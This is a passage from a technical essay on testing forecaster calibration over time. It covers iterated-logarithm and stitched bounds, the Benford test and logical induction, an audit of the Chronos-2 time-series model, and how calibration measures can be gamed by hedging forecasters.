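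Their stitched bound for skewed errors corrects for this with a second term. For α = 0.05, with V_t replaced by 1 as long as it is smaller than 1, a perfect forecaster stays within

|S_t| < √(2.06V_tℓ + 0.16ℓ²) + 0.40ℓ, where ℓ = 1.4 log log(2V_t) + 5.34.

| Forecasts of 99% (t) | Single check at 5% | Stitched bound using t | Stitched bound using V_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 20 points | 5.6 points |
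| 1,000 | 0.62 points | 6.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.20 points | 2.1 points | 0.43 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 points | 0.22 points | 0.042 points |

After 1,000 forecasts of 99%, a perfect forecaster expects 10 misses. The test fails the forecaster at 25 misses with the bound based on V_t, and at 76 with the bound based on t. It would reject 99% as too low only after about 2,000 successes in a row. For forecasts of 50%, the second term makes the bound based on V_t slightly looser than the one based on t, at 6.7 percentage points instead of 6.5 after 1,000 forecasts.

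A tester with a computer can avoid the approximations by choosing a few dozen values of η, giving each a share of the capital, and adding up the wealth using the exact value of K_t(η). The resulting tolerance has no closed formula, but the false-alarm guarantee holds for any mixture of confident and uncertain forecasts.

### From a tolerance to a confidence sequence

The same lines can also show how large a forecaster's bias is. Let θ_t be the average, over the first t forecasts, of the true probability minus the stated one. For a perfect forecaster, θ_t is always zero. A confidence sequence for θ_t is a series of intervals, one for each t, such that with probability at least 1 − α every interval contains its θ_t. The intervals that run from S_t/t minus the tolerance to S_t/t plus the tolerance form such a sequence.

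Suppose the average error on forecasts near 50% is −4 points. With the normal mixture from the table, the interval after 1,000 forecasts runs from −8.8 to +0.8 points, which includes zero. If the average error is the same after 10,000 forecasts, the interval runs from −5.6 to −2.4 points. The tester can then reject calibration and say that the forecaster has overstated the probabilities by at least 2.4 points on average. Howard and colleagues show that the coverage holds at any stopping time, even one that someone picks in hindsight because the interval looked interesting.

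For this purpose the tester can't use the bound based on V_t, which is valid only if the outcomes vary as much as the forecasts imply. They do for a perfect forecaster but may not for a biased one. The tester can use the bound based on t, which holds whatever the true probabilities are. Howard and colleagues also give an *empirical Bernstein* bound, which measures the variation from the outcomes by replacing V_t with the sum of squared differences between each outcome and a guess made beforehand. Any guess is valid, including the forecast. If a forecaster says 99% ten thousand times and is right about 99% of the time, this interval extends 0.58 percentage points either way, compared with 2.1 for the interval based on t.

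If the bias is constant, the tester can keep only the values that lie in every interval so far, which may narrow the range considerably. If the bias drifts as the forecaster improves or gets worse, the intervals may have no value in common, so it is better to use only the latest one when such changes are possible. That interval describes the average bias over the whole record, so a recent bias can go unnoticed after a long run of unbiased forecasts.

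### What the iterated logarithm pays for

Balsubramani explains the iterated logarithm as the result of spreading a finite stake over infinitely many time scales. A bettor who knew the right η in advance would reject at the 5% level once the evidence S²/(2v) reached log 20, or 3.0. After a million forecasts of 50%, the normal mixture requires 7.5 and the stitched bound 9.4. Not knowing the right bet, and so having to cover all the others, therefore adds 4.5 to the evidence required by the normal mixture and 6.4 to that required by the stitched bound. Between the millionth forecast and the billionth, the added amount rises by 3.5 for the normal mixture but only 0.6 for the stitched bound.

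Balsubramani derives the extra tolerance needed to cover every moment from a game. A Learner divides a stake of 1 among bet sizes between 0 and e^(−2). Nature then picks a size λ, and the Learner receives the stake placed on sizes up to λ, multiplied by log(1/λ). Smaller bets matter later in the stream, so by picking λ, Nature in effect picks when to cross the line. The most the Learner can guarantee is a payoff of 2. One way is to place 2/log(1/λ) of the stake on sizes up to λ, for every λ, so that the payoff is 2 whatever Nature picks. If the bets are grouped by size, with each group smaller than the previous one by a factor of e, the groups receive 1/3, 1/6, 1/10, 1/15 and so on of the stake.

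According to the paper, this is the only division that leaves Nature indifferent, but others also guarantee a payoff of 2, so the paper's description of it as forced holds only if Nature must be indifferent. The division is optimal for the payoff in this game, a simplified version of the testing problem, but it doesn't give the lowest alarm line in the long run. Its shares fall like 1/j² for the jth group, and stitching with an exponent of 2 instead of 1.4 produces a line that grows like √(4V_t log log V_t), about 41% above the law's curve.

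Much of the paper restates classical results. The method of averaging exponential bets and applying Ville's inequality is decades old, and Balsubramani introduced this division of the stake in 2014. Erdős had already found the boundary coefficients that the paper lists among its contributions. Balsubramani does offer a new way to read the integral test. Suppose the tester wants the line √(2t h(t)), and wants to have the same wealth wherever S_t meets it. The stake on the bet size that suits time t must then be proportional to √t × e^(−h(t)). Adding up these stakes over all bet sizes gives the integral from the test, so the tester can use a line exactly when that total is finite.

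After each outcome, the bets that have done well make up a larger share of total wealth. The paper also gives an exact formula for the logarithm of total wealth. It equals the average logarithm of the individual bets' wealth, weighted by their current shares, minus the relative entropy between the current shares and the initial ones. The relative entropy is the loss from not having known the right bet. The formula holds for every sequence of outcomes and follows in a few lines from a standard identity in information theory.

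### Choosing a line in practice

For records of realistic length, a normal mixture is usually the better choice. Howard and colleagues recommend their stitched bound only if the tester badly needs a simple formula. In their comparison, which also includes a numerically computed iterated-logarithm bound, the normal mixture stays the tightest over about three orders of magnitude. They add that few experiments run for more than a hundred times their earliest possible stopping time. A forecasting contest stays within that limit, but a deployed model that answers every second for years may not.

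Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, reached a similar conclusion for the case where the tester has to estimate the variance. Their main bound shrinks like √(log t / t), and at sample sizes up to about a million it was the tightest closed formula they found for averages that change over time. Howard and colleagues' iterated-logarithm bound was tighter only on extremely long records. Chugg and Ramdas also stitched their own bound to get the faster rate, and report that this helps only at rather large sample sizes.

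Robbins's mixture gives a narrower bound than stitching until the record is very long, so limiting formulas are a poor guide to choosing between them. For outcomes with standard deviation σ, Chugg and Ramdas give a limiting width of σ√(log t / t) for the mixture and σ√(2 log log t / t) for a stitched bound with the best possible constant. The second is smaller at every t where both are defined, but the formulas leave out terms, such as the one that depends on α, that reverse the order on shorter records.

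A tester who knows when monitoring will end can do better than either. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) fix the last look at Δ times the first and use all of α between the two. The tester can look any number of times in that period, and because the period is finite, a constant threshold in standard deviations is enough. By a standard approximation, the threshold for α = 0.05 is about 2.5 when Δ = 2, 2.8 when Δ = 10 and 3.1 when Δ = 100.

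The tester can also use a constant limit on |S_t|, which is very loose at first and strict at the end, like the O'Brien–Fleming rule in clinical trials. The next table compares these options for forecasts near 50%, with a first look at 1,000 forecasts and a last look at 10,000.

| Line | Tolerance at 1,000 | Tolerance at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single planned check | 3.1 points | 0.98 points |
| Horizon with a constant threshold | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
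| Horizon with a constant limit on the cumulative error | 11 points | 1.1 points |
| Normal mixture tuned for 1,000, valid for ever | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Stitched bound, valid for ever | 6.5 points | 2.1 points |

The constant threshold gains only about 6% to 12% over a well-tuned normal mixture. The constant limit suits a tester who mainly wants a verdict at the end but also wants to stop early if the forecaster is terrible. Its final tolerance is only 14% wider than a single check's.

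Mathis and Waudby-Smith illustrate the gain with one simulated experiment that compared six treatments between the 500th and the 1,500th observation. Their intervals separated the two best treatments after about 800 observations, while confidence sequences built for an endless stream had not separated them by the end. A small number of planned checks was more likely than their continuous monitoring to detect a real effect by the end, but continuous monitoring detected effects sooner on average.

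The guarantee for confidence horizons is only approximate, and the approximation improves as the first look moves later. In simulations with moderately skewed data, it became good at about 100 observations. Outcomes of 99% forecasts are much more skewed, so the first look would have to come far later. The version for dependent data also requires the average variance per forecast, V_t/t, to converge to a positive constant. A steady mix of coin tosses and near-certainties meets this condition. The condition fails if the forecasts drift towards certainty, so that V_t/t tends to zero, or if coin tosses and near-certainties alternate in longer and longer stretches, so that V_t/t keeps fluctuating. Measuring the horizon in V_t instead of t would probably help in such cases, but Mathis and Waudby-Smith don't prove such a result.

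The guarantee ends at the last planned look. The tester can continue with further horizons if they set aside part of α for each in advance. If the series of horizons is endless, the tester has to give later ones ever smaller parts of α so that the total stays finite, which brings the iterated logarithm back into the tolerance.

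## Testing many slices of the record at once

The tolerances derived so far limit the error of the whole record, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. To catch errors that cancel, the tester has to check slices of the record separately, such as forecasts near 80%, questions about elections, or a language model's answers in one language. But each added slice gives a perfect forecaster another chance to fail.

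With 20 slices that don't overlap, each checked once at the 5% level, a perfect forecaster fails at least one check about 64% of the time. With 100 slices, that rises to 99.4%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed overall false-alarm rate, α, equally among the slices. This keeps the overall rate at or below α even if the slices overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

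| Slices | Threshold in standard deviations | Forecasts per slice to catch a 3-point bias near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 4,100 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 5,200 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 6,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 11,000 |

The threshold rises slowly with the number of slices because the normal distribution has thin tails. Going from one slice to a million multiplies the forecasts needed in each slice by only five. The small size of the slices usually raises the total more. If each of 100 slices holds 1% of the record, the tester needs 520,000 forecasts altogether to have 5,200 in each.

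Equal shares require the tester to draw up a finite list of slices in advance. A tester who browses the results and then tests only the worst-looking slice has in effect tested every slice they might have picked. A paper on mathematical uncertainty dealt with an extreme version of this problem, in which the list contains every slice that a fast computer program can pick.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, asked how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it doesn't have time to prove or disprove. Their example uses Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of numbers, in which the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A first digit of 1 therefore appears about 30.1% of the time. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow this law.

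The statements in the example are about the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where n is the number of arrows. One arrow means a power, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3.

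In the Benford test, the nth statement is "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1." Each statement is either true or false, with nothing random about it. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and nobody knows a quick way to predict their first digits, so the only reasonable probability for someone with limited time is log₁₀2, or about 0.30103. A program passes if the probability it gives the nth statement converges to this value as n grows, while it runs within a set time limit.

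A programmer could pass by writing 0.30103 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a general method that would find the right probability for any sequence of this kind. They defined the kind as sequences whose statements look like flips of a coin that comes up "true" with probability p, even to someone who searches for slices where "true" comes up with a different frequency.

### The tolerance for a slice picked by a program

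Let W be a program that looks at a statement's number N and accepts or rejects it within a time limit T(N). The accepted statements form a slice. Let k(W) be the length of the program in bits, and let r(m, W) be the share of true statements among the first m in the slice. The sequence is an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if there is one constant c such that

|r(m, W) − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m / m)

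for every program W and every m from 3 up to the size of its slice. In the terms used for forecasters, someone who says p about every statement has to be calibrated on all these slices at once.

The time limit stops W from working out the answers and accepting only true statements. The factor k(W) loosens the test for programs that already contain the answers. For any sequence of coin flips, some program lists the first thousand heads and selects only those flips, so its slice is 100% heads. Such a program has to be long, so it gets a wide tolerance.

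Garrabrant and colleagues assume without proof that the statements about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern. They do prove that real coin flips meet the definition with probability 1, which is a minimum requirement for any tolerance.

### Why coin flips stay within the tolerance

The proof replaces the truth of each statement with an independent coin flip. For a fixed program W, let X_m be the number of heads among the first m flips in its slice, minus the expected number, mp. Let Φ(W) be the largest value that |X_m|/√(m log log m) reaches for m of at least 3. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that Φ(W) is finite with probability 1, so for any small ε there is a number c₂ that Φ(W) exceeds with probability at most ε. The same c₂ works for every program because every slice consists of flips of the same coin.

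The next step is to show that Φ(W) exceeds 2c₂ + 1 with probability at most ε². Suppose the ratio |X_m|/√(m log log m) first exceeds c₂ at m₁. To exceed 2c₂ + 1 at some later m₂, it has to rise by about another c₂. (The extra 1 allows for the ratio jumping past c₂ at m₁.) Garrabrant and colleagues show that the rise is at most

|X_{m₂} − X_{m₁}| / √((m₂ − m₁) log log(m₂ − m₁)).

This expression depends only on the flips after m₁, which are independent of the earlier ones, so the probability that it ever exceeds c₂ is at most ε. Multiplying the two bounds gives ε². Repeating the argument gives a probability of at most ε⁴ for about 4c₂ and ε⁸ for about 8c₂. In general, with c₃ = c₂ + 1, Φ(W) reaches 2^ℓ × c₃ with probability at most ε^(2^ℓ).

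Finally, the proof groups the programs by length. Group ℓ contains the programs with at least 2^ℓ but fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) bits, so it has at most 4^(2^ℓ) programs. A program in this group breaks the bound with constant c₃ only if its Φ(W) reaches 2^ℓ × c₃, so the probability that any program in the group breaks it is at most (4ε)^(2^ℓ). With ε = 0.01, these probabilities sum over all groups to 0.04 + 0.0016 + …, or about 4.2%. The sum tends to zero as ε shrinks, so with probability 1 some constant works for every program and every m.

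The constant c depends on the run, as in the law of the iterated logarithm. Under the definition alone, no finite record can fail, because it will always pass with a large enough c. To get a test, the tester has to fix c beforehand, and the 4.2% in the example would then be an upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

### A gap in the proof and how to close it

The bound on the rise fails when m₂ − m₁ is 1 or 2, because log log 1 is undefined and log log 2 is about −0.37, which would put a negative number under the square root. The definition avoids such values by starting at m = 3, but two values of m can still differ by less than 3.

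Requiring c₂ to be above 1.3 makes the formula valid, because a rise of c₂ then takes at least three flips. One or two extra flips change X_m by less than 2, which raises the ratio by less than 1.3.

A similar problem arises at the start, m = 3, where log log m is only 0.094. If p is close to 0 or 1, three unlikely flips can therefore give a ratio of up to 5.65, which may exceed c₂ by more than the 1 allowed in the proof. A c₂ of at least 6 solves both problems, because the ratio can't exceed 6 at m = 3, and from m = 4 on, a single flip raises it by less than 1. The rest of the proof still works, since Φ(W) is less likely to exceed a larger number.

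### What the claim of tightness covers

Garrabrant and colleagues call their formula tight because no formula that shrinks faster as m grows could replace it. They are right, because by the law of the iterated logarithm, a test with a tolerance of smaller order would eventually reject real coin flips on any infinite slice. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of blog posts with the same definition and proof, makes the same claim.

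The claim doesn't extend to k(W). The factor is proportional to k(W) because the proof uses a weak bound on large errors, under which doubling the threshold squares the probability of exceeding it. For normally distributed errors, doubling the threshold raises that probability to roughly the fourth power. A program four times as long therefore needs a threshold only about twice as high, so a factor proportional to √k(W) should be enough.

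The looser formula helps the paper's main purpose, because a wider tolerance lets more sequences count as irreducible patterns and so makes a theorem about all of them stronger. The theorem concerns an algorithm that estimates the probability of statement N by trying every fraction j/N. For each fraction, it considers pairs of short programs that both accept N. One program defines a class of similar statements, and the other selects a slice of that class. The algorithm measures the gap between the fraction and the share of true statements in the slice, in units of the tolerance, and also penalises long descriptions of the class. It chooses the fraction that does best against the most damaging slice. On every irreducible pattern, its answers converge to p.

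Someone who wants to detect miscalibration needs the opposite, a tolerance as narrow as real coin flips allow.

### Putting the program's length inside the root

A simpler method gives each program its own share of the false-alarm rate, α × 2^(−k(W)). If no program is the beginning of another, a standard result called Kraft's inequality says that these shares add up to at most α. The tester can then use any tolerance from the previous section for each slice, with the program's share in place of α. Since

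log(1/(α × 2^(−k(W)))) = k(W) log 2 + log(1/α),

the tolerance becomes, up to a constant,

√((log log m + k(W) log 2 + log(1/α)) / m).

With probability at least 1 − α, coin flips stay within the bound for every program and every m. The same holds for a perfect forecaster whose probabilities vary, because the errors in each slice still form a martingale.

For a 100-bit program, a slice of a million outcomes and α = 0.05, the factor multiplying 1/√m is 100√(log log 10⁶), or about 162, in the 2015 definition and about 8.7 in the new one. Before constants, the tolerance is therefore about 16 percentage points under the 2015 definition and 0.87 under the new one. Including the constants widens the gap. With c₂ = 6, the repaired proof gives c₃ = 7 and a tolerance of 113 points, which no slice could violate. The stitched bound, with its constants included, gives 0.64 points.

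| Program length | 2015 factor, k√(log log m) | New factor | Stitched tolerance at m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.23 points |
| 10 bits | 16 | 3.5 | 0.29 points |
| 100 bits | 162 | 8.7 | 0.64 points |
| 1,000 bits | 1,620 | 26 | 1.9 points |

A 100-bit program gets a share of about 4 × 10⁻³², but its tolerance is only three times as wide as the tolerance for a single slice chosen in advance.

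The tolerance can't be much narrower than this. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin two million times and divides the tosses into 100 blocks of 20,000. For each block, they record in one bit which half had more heads, then build those 100 bits into a program that selects the better halves. The program's slice holds a million tosses, and on average about 50.28% of them are heads, so the correct forecast of 50% is off by about 0.28 points. Apart from the few instructions needed to read the bits, the program is 100 bits long. With k bits and a slice of m tosses, the error grows like √(k/m), so the tolerance has to grow at least that fast.

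The idea of adding the complexity of the selection rule is older than the Benford test. *Random scattering of bits by prediction* (2009) credits Andrei Kolmogorov with showing that simpler selection rules leave less room for frequencies to deviate. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains why, using the length of the shortest description of a sequence. Suppose a sequence of n zeros and ones has a share f of ones and no description much shorter than nH(f) bits, where H is the entropy function. A rule with a k-bit description picks out n₁ of the elements, with a share f₁ of ones, and leaves n₂ elements with a share f₂. One could then describe the whole sequence by stating the rule and describing each part separately, so

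n₁H(f₁) + n₂H(f₂) + k ≥ nH(f), approximately.

Splitting the sequence shortens the description if f₁ and f₂ differ, but by no more than k bits. Expanding H around f shows that |f₁ − f| can be at most roughly √(2f(1 − f) × k log 2 / n₁). For a fair coin with k = 100 bits and n₁ = 1 million selected tosses, the limit is 0.59 percentage points, close to the 0.64 from the stitched bound. The formula has no log log term because the length of the sequence is fixed.

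A tester doesn't need to run all 2¹⁰⁰ programs, which would be impossible, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. The tester may therefore choose a slice after seeing the results, as long as they fixed the programming language beforehand and include the full length of the slice's program in the bound. The choice of language matters for short programs. A language that needs 50 more bits to describe the same slices adds about 35 to the sum inside the root.

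### What logical induction kept

*Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and others published a year later, kept the idea of testing every slice that an efficient procedure can pick, but dropped the rate and the factor k(W). It calls a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences converges to p on every such slice. A procedure can also give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights may vary continuously with the reasoner's own probabilities. It proves that on a pseudorandom sequence, the reasoner's probability for the nth sentence on day n converges to p. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict certain extremely distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each of them a 10% probability of being a 7.

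This definition doesn't need k(W) because it only concerns limits. There are as many programs as there are whole numbers, and on any one slice, the probability that coin flips fail to converge to p is zero. A sum of that many zeros is still zero, so coin flips pass on all slices at once with probability 1.

In exchange, the definition doesn't limit how long the frequencies can take to converge. Suppose the nth toss of a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + n^(−1/4)/2. The excess tends to zero, so the frequency of heads converges to 1/2 on every slice, and a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated in the limit. But after a million tosses, heads are about 2.1 percentage points too frequent, roughly ten times the stitched tolerance for a single slice. The 2015 definition would eventually reject this sequence for any fixed c. Ville made the same kind of objection to von Mises, and *Randomness*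 notes that it still applies when only computable selection rules are allowed.

### Shares, averages and learned bets

In practice, a tester has a list of perhaps 10 to 1,000 slices and can give larger shares of α to the ones most likely to reveal a fault, instead of setting the shares by program length.

A Bonferroni correction splits α equally among K slices, so a betting test rejects the forecaster when the wealth on any one slice reaches K/α. For 100 slices and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2,000, compared with 20 for a single test. If a forecaster says 80% about events that happen 75% of the time, a bettor who knows the true rate needs about 1,030 forecasts in that slice to reach 2,000, compared with 406 to reach 20.

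A tester can also start one bettor on each slice and reject when their average wealth reaches 20, as when dividing capital among several bets. This test rejects whenever a Bonferroni test with equal shares does, since one bettor with 2,000 brings the average of 100 bettors to at least 20. It can also reject when many slices are each moderately wrong. If there are ten bettors and each holds 30, their average exceeds 20, but each is far below the Bonferroni threshold of 200. A high average doesn't identify the faulty slices, but the tester can still name any slice whose bettor's wealth reaches 20 times the number of slices, under the same 5% guarantee.

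If the slices don't overlap, the tester can multiply the bettors' wealth instead of averaging it, because each outcome changes only one of the factors. If ten bettors have each doubled their money, the product is 1,024 and the average is 2. But if nine slices are sound and their bettors have each lost half their money, then even if the tenth bettor has multiplied their money by 500, the product is less than 1, while the average is about 50.

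These methods need a list of slices, whereas a learned bet needs only a list of features, such as the day of the week or the size of the last error. Before each outcome, the tester sets the bet to a weighted sum of the features, and afterwards adjusts the weights to favour bets that would have won. The tester has only one wealth process, so the threshold stays at 20 however many features the bet uses.

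Extra features slow the growth of the learned bet's wealth. With a standard learning method called the online Newton step, the bet's log wealth falls behind that of the best fixed weights by an amount of order d log T, for d features and T forecasts. For 10 features and 1,000 forecasts, d log T is about 69, whereas the log wealth from averaging ten separate bettors is at most log 10, or about 2.3, below that of the best bettor. These are worst-case figures and the first leaves out a constant, but averaging is likely to be faster if the fault can be detected from a single feature. The learned bet has the advantage when the fault only shows in a combination of features.

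### An audit of Chronos-2

*Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) applies learned bets to Chronos-2, a 120-million-parameter model that forecasts time series it was not trained on. Its forecasts are quantiles. The 90% quantile for tomorrow's sales, for example, is a number that sales should stay at or below with probability 90%. Each day therefore gives a yes-or-no outcome with a fixed stated probability, so the betting test applies as before.

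The real data were daily sales at 1,115 stores of the Rossmann drugstore chain from January 2013 to July 2015, with a median of 391 forecasts per store. The audit covered 21 quantile levels from 1% to 99%. One bettor used only a constant and could detect only an overall error. Others each added one of 13 features, including promotions, Saturdays, school holidays and earlier sales, and another used all 13. Chronos-2 had received the same features, so no bettor had information about the stores that the model lacked.

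The constant bettor rarely rejected Chronos-2. Bettors who knew about promotions or Saturdays rejected it far more often, so its errors on those days had partly cancelled out errors on other days. Antonov and colleagues plot the rejection rates against quantile level but give no percentages in the text. They found the same pattern on 500 artificial sales series with 1,095 forecasts each, where promotions and prices were the strongest signals. A smaller model, Moirai-2, had higher rejection rates for all features, and on the artificial data even the constant bettor rejected it at most of the quantile levels.

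With this many tests, a single rejection is weak evidence against Chronos-2. Even if its forecasts were perfect, one kind of bettor at one quantile level could reject them for up to 56 of the 1,115 stores (about 5%) on average, so the evidence comes from rejection rates well above 5%. To judge a single store at one quantile level, the paper also averages the wealth of 18 bettors, most of which use one feature each. This averaging keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% without further correction.

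To check that rate, Antonov and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 artificial series, using the exact quantiles as forecasts. The rejection rates stayed near 5% when daily sales were high, but the test rejected correct forecasts too often when sales were low. If a product sells nothing on 60% of days, the correct 50% quantile is zero, but sales are at or below it 60% of the time. If the test requires exactly 50%, a bettor will win against this correct forecast. The paper instead averages the wealth of two bettors. One bets that sales fall below the quantile too often, and the other bets that they exceed it too often. Neither bet has a positive expected profit when the forecast is correct.

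The paper also proves that if more features make learned bets profitable by a steady margin κ per forecast, the test eventually rejects with probability 1. Its bound on the average number of forecasts before rejection includes the term 1/(2κ²), which is far too high when errors are small. For a constant bias of 5 points, κ is at most 0.000625, so the term is at least 1.28 million forecasts. An informed bettor needs about 600 forecasts to detect the same bias in a 50% forecast.

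If a forecaster is calibrated given everything an auditor can see, no bet available to the auditor has a positive expected profit. The auditor then has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting the forecaster, even if the forecasts are badly wrong in ways that an auditor with more information could see.

Suppose a retailer's 90% quantile covers sales on only 70% of promotion days but on 95% of other days. If one day in five has a promotion, the quantile covers sales on 90% of days overall. If promotions come at random, a wholesaler who audits the forecasts without the promotion calendar can't distinguish them from perfect forecasts, however long the audit runs. An auditor who had the calendar and knew both coverage rates would need about 68 days on average to reach a wealth of 20. In practice promotions often come in runs, so the wholesaler might learn something from a cluster of misses.

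Antonov and colleagues illustrate the result with simulated outcomes that have the right overall frequency, but each outcome tends to repeat the previous one. In most of the settings they tried, a constant bettor had not rejected after 1,460 outcomes, while one who also used the previous outcome rejected quickly. The simulation differs slightly from the theorem's setting because the constant bettor had access to the previous outcome but did not use it.

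## How a forecaster can pass without knowing the probabilities

A test with enough tolerance to pass perfect forecasters also passes some forecasters who don't know the probabilities. The simplest one says 50% the first time and then repeats the last outcome, saying 100% after an event and 0% after a non-event. Vovk points out in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* that the cumulative error of these forecasts is always ½ or −½, so no test of overall calibration can reject them. A tester who checks the 100% forecasts separately will reject them, because one of those forecasts is wrong every time a run of events ends. Stricter tests are harder to pass without knowing the probabilities, but a forecaster who knows the test can still do it.

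### Calibration on any sequence

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated at each stated probability on any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing all the earlier forecasts, but not the current one. An opponent who saw the current forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so no forecaster could be calibrated.

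Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, outline a proof that treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster picks from the values 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1 and loses an amount equal to the calibration score, while Nature picks the outcomes. If Nature had to announce how it will randomise, the forecaster could work out the true probability of each event and round it to the nearest permitted value, which would keep the expected score low on a long record. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a random forecasting strategy that guarantees the same expected score without the announcement, whatever sequence Nature picks, although the proof doesn't show how to construct it.

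This guarantee is loose. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), reducing the error to 1/N takes about N³ forecasts, because each of N values needs about N² forecasts before chance errors shrink to that size. Reducing it to 5 percentage points therefore takes around 8,000 forecasts. By then, a perfect forecaster's ten-bin ECE would be about 1 point. Even so, a strict tolerance doesn't distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who knows the test but not the probabilities.

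### Passing any announced test

Vovk and Shafer extended the result to any battery of tests announced in advance. They combined the tests into one betting strategy for Sceptic, who announces before each round how many tickets he would buy at each possible forecast.

Suppose Sceptic will buy one ticket if the forecast is below 50% and sell one otherwise. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 50%. If the event happens, Sceptic gains 0.51 or loses 0.50. If it doesn't, Sceptic loses 0.49 or gains 0.50. The average gain is 0.005 in both cases, and it falls to 0.0005 if the forecaster uses 49.9% instead of 49%. The minimax theorem guarantees that a similar random choice exists for any bounded bet. The forecaster can shrink the average gain it allows on each bet fast enough that the total over the whole stream stays below any small ε.

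Sceptic's expected wealth therefore never exceeds 1 + ε. By Ville's inequality, a test that rejects when wealth reaches 20 will reject this forecaster with probability at most (1 + ε)/20, almost the same guarantee a perfect forecaster has.

The forecaster must know Sceptic's bet for the round, and Reality must choose the outcome without seeing the forecast. If Reality sees the forecast and works with Sceptic, Sceptic can double its money in every round. The forecaster doesn't need to randomize if the bet changes continuously with the forecast. In that case, Vovk's forecaster states a probability at which Sceptic would buy no tickets. If Sceptic would buy at every probability, the forecaster says 100%, and Sceptic can't profit from the tickets.

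*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes such methods as ways to correct past mistakes. Vovk and Shafer suggest calling the resulting probabilities "descriptions of the past" rather than predictions.

A theorem Alvaro Sandroni published in 2003 applies to any test that decides after a fixed number of forecasts. If the test passes every perfect forecaster with probability 1 − ε, a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities can use a randomized strategy that passes with probability 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. Narrowing the tolerance can't prevent this without also failing perfect forecasters more often.

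The strategy in the theorem may take too much computation to be practical. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes encode a large number and then its factors. The test fails any forecaster who doesn't give the correct factors a high probability. To pass on every sequence, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which no known algorithm can do quickly on an ordinary computer. The test itself is quick to run.

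### When honesty scores worse

A forecaster who does know the probabilities may also have a reason not to state them. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues call a measure truthful if stating the true probabilities at least approximately minimises its expected value. Most common calibration measures are far from truthful.

In the simplest example, questions come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second always resolves "no" and the third always resolves "yes". An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 4, which gives an ECE of 4/300, or 1.3 percentage points.

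A hedging forecaster also says 50% for the coin toss. After heads, the hedger says 50% for the second question, despite knowing that the answer is no, and 100% for the third. After tails, the hedger says 0% for the second question and 50% for the third, despite knowing that the answer is yes. Each block then has two 50% forecasts, one followed by a yes and the other by a no. The hedger gets an ECE of exactly zero by saying 50% in every block for a question whose answer they know.

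A forecaster can hedge even when no outcome is certain. An appendix to *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) gives a method that works for any independent events with probabilities not too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the forecaster says 50% for the first 5,000 of 10,000 fair coin tosses and sees 35 more heads than expected, a typical excess. Saying 52% from then on reduces the cumulative error by an average of 0.02 per toss, so it returns to zero after about 1,750 tosses. The forecaster can then go back to saying 50%, and repeat the adjustment if necessary.

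Binning the two values separately would reveal this, but *smooth calibration error* doesn't. This measure multiplies each error by a weight between −1 and 1 that can change only gradually with the forecast, then takes the largest total that any such weighting gives. When the cumulative error returns to zero, the measure is at most 35 × 0.02 = 0.7 events. An honest forecaster's smooth calibration error would average about 40 events after all 10,000 tosses.

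An even simpler trick is to state the base rate every time. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. With 1,000 forecasts and bins 10 points wide, an honest forecaster's ECE averages about 2.5 points. A forecaster who always states the base rate of 50% has an average ECE of about 1.3 points, because pooling the forecasts in one bin lets more of the chance errors cancel.

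### Measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues propose the *subsampled smooth calibration error* (SSCE). It includes each forecast in a sample with probability ½, computes the smooth calibration error of the sample, and averages over all possible samples. The hedger can still make the errors in the full record cancel, but many samples will contain only one error from a cancelling pair.

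In the three-question example, this removes the whole advantage. For both forecasters, each block adds ½ to the sampled error with probability ¼, subtracts ½ with probability ¼, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so their SSCEs are equal on average.

| 100 blocks of three questions | Honest forecaster | Hedger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% forecasts | 100 | 200 |
| Average ECE | 1.3 points | 0 |
| Average SSCE | 2.8 events | 2.8 events |
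| Average Brier score | 0.083 | 0.167 |

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected SSCE is at most a constant times the lowest that any forecaster could achieve. Hedging could still lower the expected SSCE somewhat.

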